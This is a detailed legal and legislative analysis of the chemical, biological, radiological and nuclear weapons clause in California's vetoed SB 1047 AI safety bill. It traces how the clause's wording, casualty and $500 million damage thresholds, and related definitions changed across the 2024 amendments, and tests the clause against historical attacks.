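# The weapons-of-mass-destruction clause in California's SB 1047 and how its amendments changed it

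## What SB 1047 required and how it moved through the legislature

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, better known as SB 1047, would have required companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models to guard against a short list of catastrophes, which it called "critical harms". Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

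The first item on the list, referred to here as the weapons clause, covered cases in which someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and caused mass casualties. Chemical weapons poison people, and biological weapons infect them or expose them to toxins from living things. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons get their force from splitting or fusing atoms.

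Besides weapons of mass destruction, the bill covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting with little human supervision, but only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A final catch-all category covered other grave harms "of comparable severity".

### Author, sponsors and opponents

Senators Roth and Stern had joined Wiener, a Democrat, as coauthors by April, and Senator Rubio had joined by June. In California a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that proposes and campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The main opponents were trade associations, among them the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Both lists come from *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024),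 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June.

Meta, which releases models that others can download and modify, wrote to lawmakers opposing the bill. In the letter, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), deputy chief privacy officer Rob Sherman argued that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open-source models that startups depend on, rely on standards that did not yet exist, and fragment regulation.

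The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the bill would place only a light burden on developers. It pointed out that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do, and that developers needed a shutdown switch only for models they controlled. The limit on the shutdown requirement only partly addresses the open-source complaint. A company would not have had to shut down copies that others had downloaded, but its duty to take care against catastrophe and the ban on risky releases also covered modified copies, no matter who held them.

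### Which models the bill covered

Most of the bill applied only to the developer of a "covered model". In the enrolled text, the final version that went to the governor, a model could qualify in either of two ways:

- Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million.
- Its developer took an existing covered model and fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

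Developers would have made their own reasonable estimates of training cost, based on average cloud-computing prices when training began. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the thresholds for computing operations each year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. If computing became cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations could therefore cost less than $100 million and fall outside the bill, regardless of the model's capabilities.

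Wiener's first version had no cost threshold. Under the 7 February print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a model also counted if it could reasonably be expected to match the benchmark performance of one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The Legislature's 5 June print replaced this performance test with the $100 million threshold. After that, a cheap model that could provide the same information about pathogens as an expensive one fell outside the bill, unless it was a copy or offshoot of a covered model.

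Under the bill, a "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned too lightly to become covered models themselves. The August amendments changed the last group. In the California Legislature's print of 3 July, a copy qualified if it was fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. The enrolled text has the same limit but adds that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to strip out its safeguards fits none of the four descriptions, unless it also runs inside other software. This looks like a drafting slip, since the same phrase makes sense in the definition of a covered model. Its effect is limited because the developer still had to test for the risks of later modification, which under the bill included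 fine-tuning.

### What developers had to do

The enrolled text set out duties by stage of a model's life. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and build the means for a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model, and any derivatives under the developer's control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its precautions, how it would test the model, and when it would shut the model down. Senior staff had to make sure the company followed the protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could ask for the full one.

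Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also had to put safeguards in place and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

The bill also required an outside auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement to the Attorney General. Developers had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. The Attorney General could sue over violations.

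Nearly all of this depends on the meaning of critical harm. These provisions of the enrolled text take their content from the definition (section numbers refer to the Business and Professions Code unless marked otherwise):

- The safety protocol had to specify protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed one (22603(a)(3)).
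- A general duty to take other appropriate measures was a duty to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm (22603(a)(8)).
- The assessment before release asked whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm. The safeguards had to prevent that, and the developer had to make such harms traceable to the model as far as reasonably possible (22603(b)).
- The ban on release applied where the risk of critical harm was unreasonable (22603(c)).
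- In the annual statement the company had to assess the nature and size of the critical harms its model might bring about, and the chance that its protocol would fail to prevent them (22603(f)).
- An event was a reportable incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm (22602(c) and 22603(g)). In February the theft of a covered model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, had counted on its own.
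- Employees could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the state without retaliation, even where the company had broken no law (22607).
- The Government Operations Agency would have aimed its thresholds at models posing a significant risk of critical harm, and issued guidance on preventing it (Government Code 11547.6).

So an exclusion from the definition narrowed the tests, the safeguards, the reports and the ban on release. Only a few duties did not depend on the definition. Developers still needed the shutdown capability and the protection against theft. Companies that rent out large computing clusters still had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, whatever the customer meant to build.

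### Ten amendments and a veto

A California bill can change at several points, and each change produces a new dated print. The legislator carrying the bill can rewrite it through author's amendments while a committee still has it, usually before the hearing. The committee can also vote to pass the bill on condition that it changes, which produces committee amendments. Either house can also amend the bill on the floor. If the second house amends it, the first must agree to the changes. Staff then prepare the enrolled text, and the governor signs or vetoes it. Two thirds of each house can override a veto.

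The page on the act at FastDemocracy (2024), a bill tracker that reproduces the official log of actions, shows which route each amendment took. It lists ten amendment dates, five in each house, and the same dates appear in the header of the California Legislature's version of the enrolled bill and on LegiScan (2024), another tracker. An amendment's route is weak evidence of who thought of the change. For example, the June committee amendments came with promises from Wiener to keep working with the committee on the bill's terminology.

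Until June, the list of harms appeared under the heading "hazardous capability", which meant a model's capability to be used to enable one of the harms in a way "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". That condition is the added-difficulty test. During that time, "critical harm" was only a cross-reference to the list.

| Print (2024) | Route | Did the definition of harm change? | Section of the Business and Professions Code |
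|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced in the Senate | First wording | 22602(n), with a cross-reference at 22602(g) |
| 20 March | Author's amendments | No | 22602(n) |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | No | 22602(n) |
| 16 April | Author's amendments | No | 22602(n) |
| 30 April | Author's amendments | No, unless "grave" entered the catch-all here | 22602(n) |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | No, unless "grave" entered the catch-all here | 22602(n) |
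| 5 June | Author's amendments in the Assembly | Yes: added-difficulty test reworded, item on crimes by a model narrowed, dollar amounts tied to inflation | 22602(n)(1) and (n)(3) |
| 20 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | Yes: list moved under "critical harm", added-difficulty test dropped, mass casualties added beside the dollar amounts, exclusion for public information added | 22602(g) replaces 22602(n) |
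| 3 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Yes: items on cyberattacks and crimes rewritten, public-information exclusion reworded, exclusion for other software added | 22602(g)(1)(B), (g)(1)(C) and (g)(2) |
| 19 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Yes, here or on 22 August: "enabled" became "materially enabled", cyberattack item and public-information exclusion reworded, third exclusion added | 22602(g)(1) and (g)(2) |
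| 22 August | Assembly floor | Possibly: some of the changes listed for 19 August may date from here | 22602(g)(1) and (g)(2) |
| 3 September | Enrolled | No | 22602(g) |

The spring amendments mostly changed parts of the bill other than the harm list. The California Legislature's 8 April text kept the list exactly as Wiener introduced it but changed the definitions of an AI model and a covered model. The 16 April text replaced the "positive safety determination", a finding that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, with a "limited duty exemption" on the same ground. Developers no longer had to decide whether they could make such a finding; they could choose to claim the exemption. The harm list's catch-all changed from "other threats" on 16 April to "other grave threats" by 5 June.

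The substantive changes came in the summer. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a policy tracker's account of the June revisions, described a softer standard for the exemption and a narrower definition of hazardous capability. Two weeks later the Privacy Committee removed both the exemption and the "hazardous capability" heading. But the 3 July version still required developers to test whether a model could help create others with "hazardous capabilities", a term the bill no longer defined. The August revisions fixed this leftover reference.

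The August amendments also eliminated the bill's planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and redirected reports meant for it to the Attorney General. They removed the penalty of perjury from the annual certification, and the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) noted that no criminal violations remained. Some of the pressure for change came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Crouse (2024) credited the company in the headline *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

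Votes against the bill increased even as its definition of harm narrowed. Three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly committees voted 8 to 0 in June, 9 to 1 in early July and 11 to 3 on 15 August. The full Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August. Ghaffary (2024) reported that day in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* that the bill had drawn praise and criticism from national figures. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 on 29 August. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it 20 days later. He then convened a working group on frontier models, and in 2025 Wiener carried a second bill, SB 53, the subject of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

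The weapons clause is the only one of the four harms whose wording and punctuation are identical in the February print and the enrolled text. Legislators rewrote the sentence that introduces the list, changed the other three items, and added three exclusions where the first version had none. The bill could therefore cover a scenario involving a nerve agent or an engineered virus in February but not in August, or the reverse.

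## The words of the weapons clause

The weapons clause covers "the creation or use of" any of the four kinds of CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". It has the same words and commas in the California Legislature's February print, at section 22602(n)(1)(A), and in the enrolled text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), at section 22602(g)(1)(A).

Neither version defines the clause's main terms, including "weapon" and "mass casualties". The February list of definitions has 21 entries and the enrolled list has 15, and both cover "person", "model weight" and "fine-tuning". If the bill had not been vetoed, a court interpreting the clause would have had to start from the ordinary meaning of the words and look for help in the rest of the bill.

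### Creation or use

The clause covers either creating or using a weapon, if mass casualties follow. It would apply if a model helped someone make a nerve agent but did not help release it, or helped release an agent the attacker already had. The clause does not separately mention acquiring a weapon. If a model helped plan the theft of a finished weapon, the thief would not have created anything, so the state would have had to argue that the theft helped enable the weapon's later use.

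The clause also applies whether the weapon is made or used by a terrorist, an army or, in the enrolled text, the model itself. The act does not have to be a crime, whereas the bill's item on harm by poorly supervised models covers only conduct that would be criminal if a human did it. The victims do not have to be in California, although the bill limits "critical infrastructure" to systems whose loss would badly affect the state.

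The phrase "in a manner that results in mass casualties" could apply to both "creation" and "use", or only to "use". Lawyers have a rule of thumb for each reading. One attaches a qualifying phrase to the whole list before it, and the other attaches it only to the nearest item. If the phrase applied only to "use", making any CBRN weapon would be a critical harm, even if nobody used it.

The wording fits that reading poorly. "Creation" and "use" share the object "weapon", and the qualifying phrase follows that word, so nothing ties the phrase to "use" alone. The bill also calls everything on the list a harm, and its catch-all uses the listed harms to measure the severity of others, but an unused weapon has not yet harmed anyone.

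People who worked on the bill seem to have read it the same way. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, wrote that CBRN risk "only qualifies if it results in mass casualties". Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted that comment in their April analysis and did not dispute it. In June, staff of the Assembly privacy committee described the ban on release as covering only extreme cases, with unreasonable risks of "mass casualties or massive economic damages".

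So a weapon in storage was probably not a critical harm. Without a deliberate attack, "creation" could meet the clause only if making the weapon itself caused mass casualties, for example if a virus escaped from the maker's laboratory. The word also helps the state when one person makes a weapon and another uses it, since the state could point to the model's help in making it.

This matters less because the developer's duties were mostly about risk. Suppose a user makes a nerve agent with a model's help and the police seize it unopened. No critical harm has happened, but the developer has good evidence that its model can help cause one. The developer might also have had to report the episode, since the enrolled text listed "malicious use" of a model's weights among the possible safety incidents.

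### Which weapons counted

The clause treats all four types of weapon alike, so it matters little which type a weapon is. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is arguably both a chemical and a biological weapon, and the clause covers it either way. Conventional explosives fall outside the clause no matter how many people they kill.

The word "weapon" is harder to interpret. In ordinary use, it implies that somebody means to do harm. If scientists used a model to engineer a virus for vaccine research and then lost control of it, the virus would probably not be a weapon, even if it killed thousands, and the state would have had to rely on the catch-all. Improvised attacks are also hard to classify. Someone who ruptures a chlorine tank beside a town is using a chemical to kill people, but it is debatable whether a tank of industrial chlorine is a "chemical weapon". There would be the same doubt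 about an attack that released radiation from a power station.

California already had a statute that dealt with some of this. The state's Penal Code contains a definition of "weapon of mass destruction", which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces. Its main features are:

- It lists nerve agents by name, including sarin and VX, along with choking, blood and blister agents.
- It covers toxins, genetically engineered pathogens and living carriers of disease.
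- It covers devices that scatter radioactive material, with or without an explosion.
- It treats the intentional release of an industrial chemical as the use of such a weapon if the person means to cause harm and puts people or animals at risk of serious injury, illness or death, or endangers the environment.
- It exempts lawful industrial use, and research by institutions that hold any federal registration they need.

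Under that definition the attack on the chlorine tank would count. But the definition applies only to its own article of the Penal Code, and SB 1047's definitions do not refer to it. A court could still have borrowed from it to interpret "weapon". A developer could fairly have replied that the drafters cited the Penal Code in the item on harm by poorly supervised models and could have done so in the weapons clause too. Even if a court had borrowed the definition, SB 1047 would still have required mass casualties, which the Penal Code definition does not.

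The bill's opening findings, which give the Legislature's reasons for acting, list different weapons. The Legislature warns there that future AI could enable the creation and spread of weapons of mass destruction, "such as biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons", and also of "weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities", but it does not mention radiological weapons. This passage is the same in the February and enrolled texts, and the amendments never made the two lists match.

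The gap would probably have had no legal effect, because "such as" introduces examples and a general finding would not normally override an explicit word in a definition. It might have given a developer a weak argument that radiological weapons were not a priority.

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" appears in the bill's findings but not in the clause, and public accounts of the bill often used it. KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* quoted the finding to explain the purpose of safety testing. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, written to correct errors about the bill, described its aim as preventing mass casualties from "a weapon of mass destruction".

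This is fine as shorthand, but it doesn't show how the clause works. The clause sets no minimum size or power for the weapon. It applies if the weapon hurts enough people, so it can cover a crude device but not a nuclear bomb that fails to go off.

### How many casualties

The bill sets no number for "mass casualties" and leaves open whether the injured count. In military and medical usage, a casualty is usually anyone killed or hurt, but in everyday speech many people take the word to mean deaths. Emergency planners often call an event a mass-casualty incident when there are more victims than local services can handle. That standard would be an odd way to judge an AI model, because the same attack might qualify in a rural county but not in Los Angeles.

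The enrolled text suggests that "mass casualties" includes serious injuries as well as deaths. Its item on harm by poorly supervised models requires mass casualties or a large sum in damage, from conduct that results in "death, great bodily injury, property damage, or property loss". If only deaths counted as casualties, a crime that maimed thousands but killed nobody could qualify only through the damage figure, and the mention of great bodily injury would make less sense. A court would normally give "mass casualties" the same meaning in the weapons clause. However, the words about bodily injury were not in the February version, so they are poor evidence of what Senator Wiener meant by the phrase when he introduced the bill.

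The Judiciary Committee's staff called the level of "potential carnage" that the bill required "substantial". The neighbouring items, which set a threshold of $500 million in damage, also suggest that the harm had to be large. Neither source settles whether 15 or 40 victims would be enough.

The clause also does not specify whether casualties from separate attacks are counted together. In February, the item on cyberattacks covered damage from "a single incident or multiple related incidents", but the weapons clause never included such wording. A court might have concluded that one weapon had to cause all the casualties, or it might have treated a series of attacks with a single batch of poison as one "use".

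The vague casualty threshold matters mainly for cruder weapons that might hurt a few dozen people. A developer worried about a pandemic virus or a nuclear explosion does not need to know whether the line is at 20 victims or 200. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, set a numerical threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

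### Two past attacks as tests

Two well-known attacks show where the uncertainty is, if we assume that the attackers in both had help from a covered model and that the bill's other conditions were met.

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 13 people, or 14 counting a victim who died in 2020. More than 5,000 others sought medical care, many of them with mild symptoms.

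Sarin is a chemical weapon, and the group made and used it, so the only open question is whether the attack caused mass casualties. It easily qualifies if injuries count, even excluding people with mild symptoms, but the case is closer if only deaths count. Most people would probably still call 13 deaths from a nerve agent "mass casualties", but a company facing a lawsuit could plausibly have disputed that.

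The anthrax letters are a much harder case. In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died, and 17 others fell ill but survived.

Spores mailed to people to hurt them are a biological weapon in the ordinary sense, but they less clearly fit the Penal Code definition. It describes weaponized agents as ones prepared for spreading by "explosive, thermal, pneumatic, or mechanical means", and an envelope may not qualify, although the definition also has a separate category for restricted biological agents.

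The bigger problem is the number of victims. Five deaths would probably not be enough. All twenty-two victims might be enough, but they fell ill over several weeks, in different places, after more than one mailing. The state would have had to persuade a court that the injured count as well as the dead, and that victims of separate mailings can be counted together. On balance, the attack probably falls outside the clause. The cost of closing and cleaning contaminated buildings would not have helped the state's case, because the weapons clause does not consider financial damage.

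A developer testing a new model, by contrast, would not have had a final casualty count. Both attacks hurt far fewer people than they could have. If a model could guide a novice to a working anthrax weapon, the developer would have had to consider what a more capable attacker might do with the same help. The clause could therefore have applied to a model that made such an attack possible, even though the 2001 attack probably caused too few casualties to qualify.

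### Where the wording came from

SB 1047 was Wiener's second bill on the subject. In September 2023 he had introduced SB 294, an "intent bill", which states what the Legislature means to do and leaves the detailed text for later. Akin's *California Senate Bill 294*, a law firm's note from October 2023, pointed out that the bill did not define the "frontier" models it was about.

Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that bill in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023). Several ideas in the announcement returned in SB 1047, including duties based on the computing power used in training, a public computing cluster and identity checks on large cloud customers. The office also warned that future language models could make large-scale harm easier through "the misuse of biology, chemical weapons, and other dangerous technologies". The announcement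 did not mention nuclear or radiological weapons, or any level of casualties.

A closer match appeared the next month in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its first example of such a task was making it substantially easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons.

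| Text | Weapons listed | What people might do with them | Casualties required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Scott Wiener's office on SB 294, September 2023 | Chemical weapons and "the misuse of biology" | Misuse | No |
| Definition in Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Design, synthesize, acquire or use | No |
| Findings of SB 1047, February 2024 | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber-offensive | Create and proliferate | No |
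| Weapons clause of SB 1047, February 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Create or use | Yes |

The order and the weapons clause both list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in that sequence. This is weak evidence of copying, because "CBRN" was a stock phrase in government long before 2023. The items that follow weapons in each list are more suggestive of copying. The order goes on to powerful offensive cyber operations and models that evade human control, while SB 1047 goes on to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and then crimes by a model acting on its own.

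There is good evidence that the order influenced the bill as a whole. According to KQED, Wiener said SB 1047 "draws heavily" on it. The Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that the bill used the order's computing threshold. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in a statement of support that the bill "picks up where the White House Executive Order on AI left off".

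But none of these statements concerns the weapons clause. The clause resembles the order's definition, and the bill's author said he had relied on the order, so borrowing is likely but not documented. The origin of the casualty condition is less clear, since it appears in neither the order's definition nor the announcement of SB 294. Someone added it between September 2023 and February 2024, or took it from another source. The bill did not depend legally on the order, so the order's repeal on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*) would not have voided it.

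The sponsors' statements at the launch do not settle the matter, because none of them mentioned weapons. Senator Scott Wiener's office collected the statements in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spoke of avoiding AI's "most severe risks", Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice spoke of protecting future generations, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California spoke of public access to computing. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, commented only on the danger that adversaries might steal a powerful model.

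The release warned of "novel biological weapons", and Wiener told Politico that more powerful models brought risks including "weapons of mass destruction". These remarks help explain why the list included weapons, but not how the drafters chose the clause's wording.

### Objections to the undefined terms

Critics often called the bill vague in 2024, and their main published complaints were about words outside the weapons clause. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, objected that developers had to report "unsafe" behaviour by a model without knowing what "unsafe" meant. A coalition of industry groups led by the Chamber also told the Judiciary Committee that it could not tell which models the bill covered or which "industry best practices" developers had to follow. The committee's staff partly agreed, and Wiener promised to keep working to make the bill clearer.

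Some of those words changed. By 16 April the California Legislature's text tied the model's behaviour to an increased risk that someone would use a hazardous capability. The enrolled text removed "unsafe" from the definition of a reportable incident, which by then depended on the risk of critical harm. Removing the word only partly answered the Chamber's objection, because a developer deciding whether to report a weapons incident now had to work out what "mass casualties" meant.

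Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* warned more broadly that "Key terms are uncertain" and that this could lead to regulatory abuse. The warning could apply to "weapon" and "mass casualties", but the summary did not single them out.

A commenter on *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, responded to this kind of worry by imagining a governor who tried to use the bill to shut down a chatbot over political posts. The commenter argued that this would fail because the bill was "very specific" about which harms counted. The argument is good for that scenario, since offensive posts don't resemble any harm on the list, but it does not help with a borderline weapons case. The commenter's summary, "creating weapons of mass destruction", also left out the casualty condition, which made the clause sound broader than it was.

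The Future of Life Institute objected that the weapons clause was too narrow. Property damage counted for cyberattacks and for crimes by a model but not for weapons, and the institute asked Wiener to add it to the weapons clause. The change would have mattered most for radiological weapons. A device that spread radioactive dust through a city centre might injure few people but leave the area unusable for years. That could have qualified as a weapons harm under the institute's proposal, but not under the clause as Wiener introduced it or as the Legislature passed it.

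## Mass casualties, $500 million and harms of comparable severity

SB 1047 measured the severity of a harm by casualties and by dollars of damage. In every version of the bill, the weapons clause used only casualties.

The bill introduced in February measured harm from cyberattacks and from crimes by a model only in dollars, requiring at least $500 million in damage for each. The catch-all had no measure of its own and covered other threats "of comparable severity" to the listed harms.

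| | 7 February | 5 June | 20 June | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million | $500 million | Mass casualties or $500 million | Mass casualties or $500 million |
| Crimes by a model | $500 million | $500 million | Mass casualties or $500 million | Mass casualties or $500 million |
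| Catch-all | "Other threats" of comparable severity | "Other grave threats" of comparable severity | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity |
| Do the dollar amounts rise with inflation? | No | Yes, from 2026 | Yes, from 2026 | Yes, from 2026 |

The February wording left gaps for both cyberattacks and weapons. If hackers had used a model to take over a water plant and poison the supply, killing 300 people and causing $20 million in repairs, the attack would, on its face, have fallen far short of the $500 million damage threshold. A nerve agent that closed an empty office district for a year would have been very expensive, but it would not have met the mass-casualty requirement because nobody was hurt.

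The bill never defined "damage", so the state might have tried to assign a dollar value to the 300 deaths. Federal agencies routinely do this when they weigh a regulation's costs and benefits. The US Department of Transportation used a value of about $13 million per life in 2023, so about 40 deaths would come to $500 million.

The California Legislature's 5 June print gives some support to the reading that bodily harm counts towards the $500 million. Under that version, a crime by a model had to cause $500 million of damage and also involve either bodily harm or the theft of, or harm to, property. If only property damage counted towards the $500 million, every crime that reached the figure would already have harmed property, and the words about bodily harm would have added nothing. The argument isn't conclusive, because those words might still have mattered if the $500 million included lost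 business. Ordinary English also weighs against this reading, since "damage" usually refers to things rather than people.

The state could also have used the catch-all, arguing that the attack on the water plant was one of the "other threats" because 300 deaths from a cyberattack are as severe as 300 deaths from a nerve agent. That argument would have been reasonable, but the state would have had to persuade a court to accept it.

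### The Future of Life Institute's objection

The Future of Life Institute asked for property damage to be counted for weapons as part of a wider objection to the bill's measures. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis for a hearing on 2 April, quotes the institute's comments at length.

The institute called the $500 million threshold "remarkably high" and asked Wiener to remove it from the items on cyberattacks and crimes by a model. It also argued that developers would struggle to apply the figure in early testing. The institute wanted developers to assess and reduce the risk of a model helping to attack critical infrastructure, whether or not the damage would "verifiably exceed $500 million".

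The $500 million threshold was high, but cyberattacks had exceeded it without help from a frontier model. Two weeks after Wiener introduced the bill, a ransomware attack shut down Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims for much of the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put the cost at $872 million for the first quarter of 2024 alone.

The institute's point about testing is stronger. A test can show that a model finds and exploits a flaw in a power station's control software. To estimate the damage in dollars, the developer also has to guess which station an attacker would choose and how long the power would stay off. But casualties are just as hard to predict, since a developer testing for help with biological weapons would have to guess how many people an attacker could infect. The institute did not object to "mass casualties" on this ground.

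Uncertainty about whether damage would reach $500 million did not necessarily help developers. Under the February version of the bill, a developer could declare its model safe only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A company that couldn't tell whether an attack would cause $300 million or $600 million in damage could hardly have excluded that possibility.

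The institute proposed no lower figure to replace the threshold. Without a minimum, a model that helped someone extort $50,000 from a small town's water company might have counted as having a hazardous capability. That would have been hard to reconcile with Wiener's description of the bill at the time as aimed at a narrow class of extraordinarily harmful capabilities.

The institute's request about weapons also needed a minimum level of harm. An envelope of ricin that closes a post office for a day causes some loss, but few people would consider it comparable to a nuclear explosion. The institute could have asked for the $500 million alternative that later appeared in summaries of the bill, which would have covered the contamination of a city centre but not the closure of a post office.

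The committee's staff introduced the institute's proposals as a way to get "a more inclusive universe of critical harms", but took no position on them. Wiener's reply in the analysis addresses why large models need guardrails at all, and does not mention the $500 million or property damage.

### What changed in June

The main change to the measures of harm came with amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), includes a marked-up bill that adds "Mass casualties or" before "at least five hundred million dollars" in both the cyberattack item and the item on crimes by a model. The markup does not change the weapons clause.

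The amendment dealt with the gap in the water plant example, where many people die but repairs cost little. It did not make the changes the Future of Life Institute had asked for. The $500 million threshold stayed, and property damage still did not count under the weapons clause.

Staff explained most of the June amendments in detail, in ten passages with separate headings that cover matters such as outside audits, the meaning of "developer" and the end of the exemption for models thought to be safe. None of these passages mentions the new casualty measure. In an eleventh, "Various language changes", staff wrote that the amendments update wording throughout the bill "to clarify the bill's scope and requirements". That could cover the new measure, but staff did not explain there why it was added or why the weapons clause stayed the same.

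One of the staff's examples shows why the change mattered, although they did not make this connection themselves. In explaining a different amendment, they worried that the added-difficulty test might stop the bill from covering "an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree", because the attacker could just as easily have used a knife. But under the 5 June text, the robot would also have had to cause $500 million of damage, which a stabbing spree is unlikely to do. The bill could cover the example only with the casualty measure, and even then only if the robot caused mass casualties.

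The amendment probably changed the bill's reach less than it seems to, because a cyberattack that killed hundreds could already have qualified through the catch-all. After June the state no longer needed to rely on the catch-all for such an attack, and a developer writing its safety tests could see from the list itself that it had to consider deaths from cyberattacks.

The change also made the weapons clause look odd. In February each specific item had one measure, so the absence of a dollar figure for weapons did not stand out. By the end of June, weapons were the only specific item with a single measure, and people summarising the bill often missed this:

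- The privacy committee's own analysis described critical harms in general as those "resulting in mass casualties or $500 million in damages, as specified".
- The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047*, a summary of the August text, applied "mass casualties and/or at least $500 million in damages" to CBRN weapons as well as to the other harms. This was close to what the institute had asked for in the spring and had not got.
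- Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, also applied both measures to weapons in its account of the bill that passed.
- The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* got the weapons clause right but made the opposite mistake with its neighbours. It gave only the $500 million figure for cyberattacks and crimes by a model, two months after the casualty measure had joined it.

A reader of the law firm's summary would conclude that a weapon that killed nobody but did $600 million of damage was plainly a critical harm, but under the actual clause it was not.

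### The dollar figure and inflation

Nobody seems to have publicly explained why Wiener chose $500 million rather than, say, $100 million or $1 billion. Committee staff called the harms "substantial" and the damage "massive", but those words would fit any of these figures.

The $500 million figure never changed, but on 5 June the Legislature added a sentence that would have adjusted it for inflation every year from 1 January 2026. The adjustments would have followed California's consumer price index, with the result rounded to the nearest $100. The 16 April text has no such sentence.

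The inflation adjustment kept the $500 million threshold constant in real terms. Without it, the bill would have covered slightly smaller harms each year as prices rose. If prices rose by 3% a year, ten annual adjustments would raise the threshold to about $672 million.

The weapons clause had no dollar amount to adjust for inflation. Inflation could have affected weapons cases only if someone used the damage figure to judge whether a harm was of "comparable severity" under the catch-all clause.

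Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, set the damage figure at $1 billion. An early analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection paired that figure with more than 100 deaths, and the number of deaths later fell to 50. If the two measures were meant to match, one death was equivalent to about $10 million of damage at first and about $20 million after the change, but the figures may just have been round numbers.

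### "Precise instructions" for a cyberattack

After the June amendments, the cyberattack item still covered any model that caused or enabled a sufficiently damaging attack, whatever form its help took. The California Legislature's enrolled text narrowed the item to damage from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," an attack or a series of attacks.

The phrase about instructions probably dates from 3 July, when the Legislature rewrote the cyberattack item for the first time after the June amendments. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, a news report written after the bill passed, is part of the evidence. It quotes the item as covering a model that "provides precise instructions". It also quotes the ban on release as applying to models that "can cause or enable" critical harm, but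 the enrolled text says "will cause or materially enable". The report therefore appears to be based on a version of the bill that predates at least some of the August amendments.

The separate case of a model conducting the attack itself came later, probably in August. It is missing from the ASIS report and the *Section-By-Section Summary*, although the latter includes other changes announced in August. A summary can leave words out, so its absence is only moderate evidence of the date.

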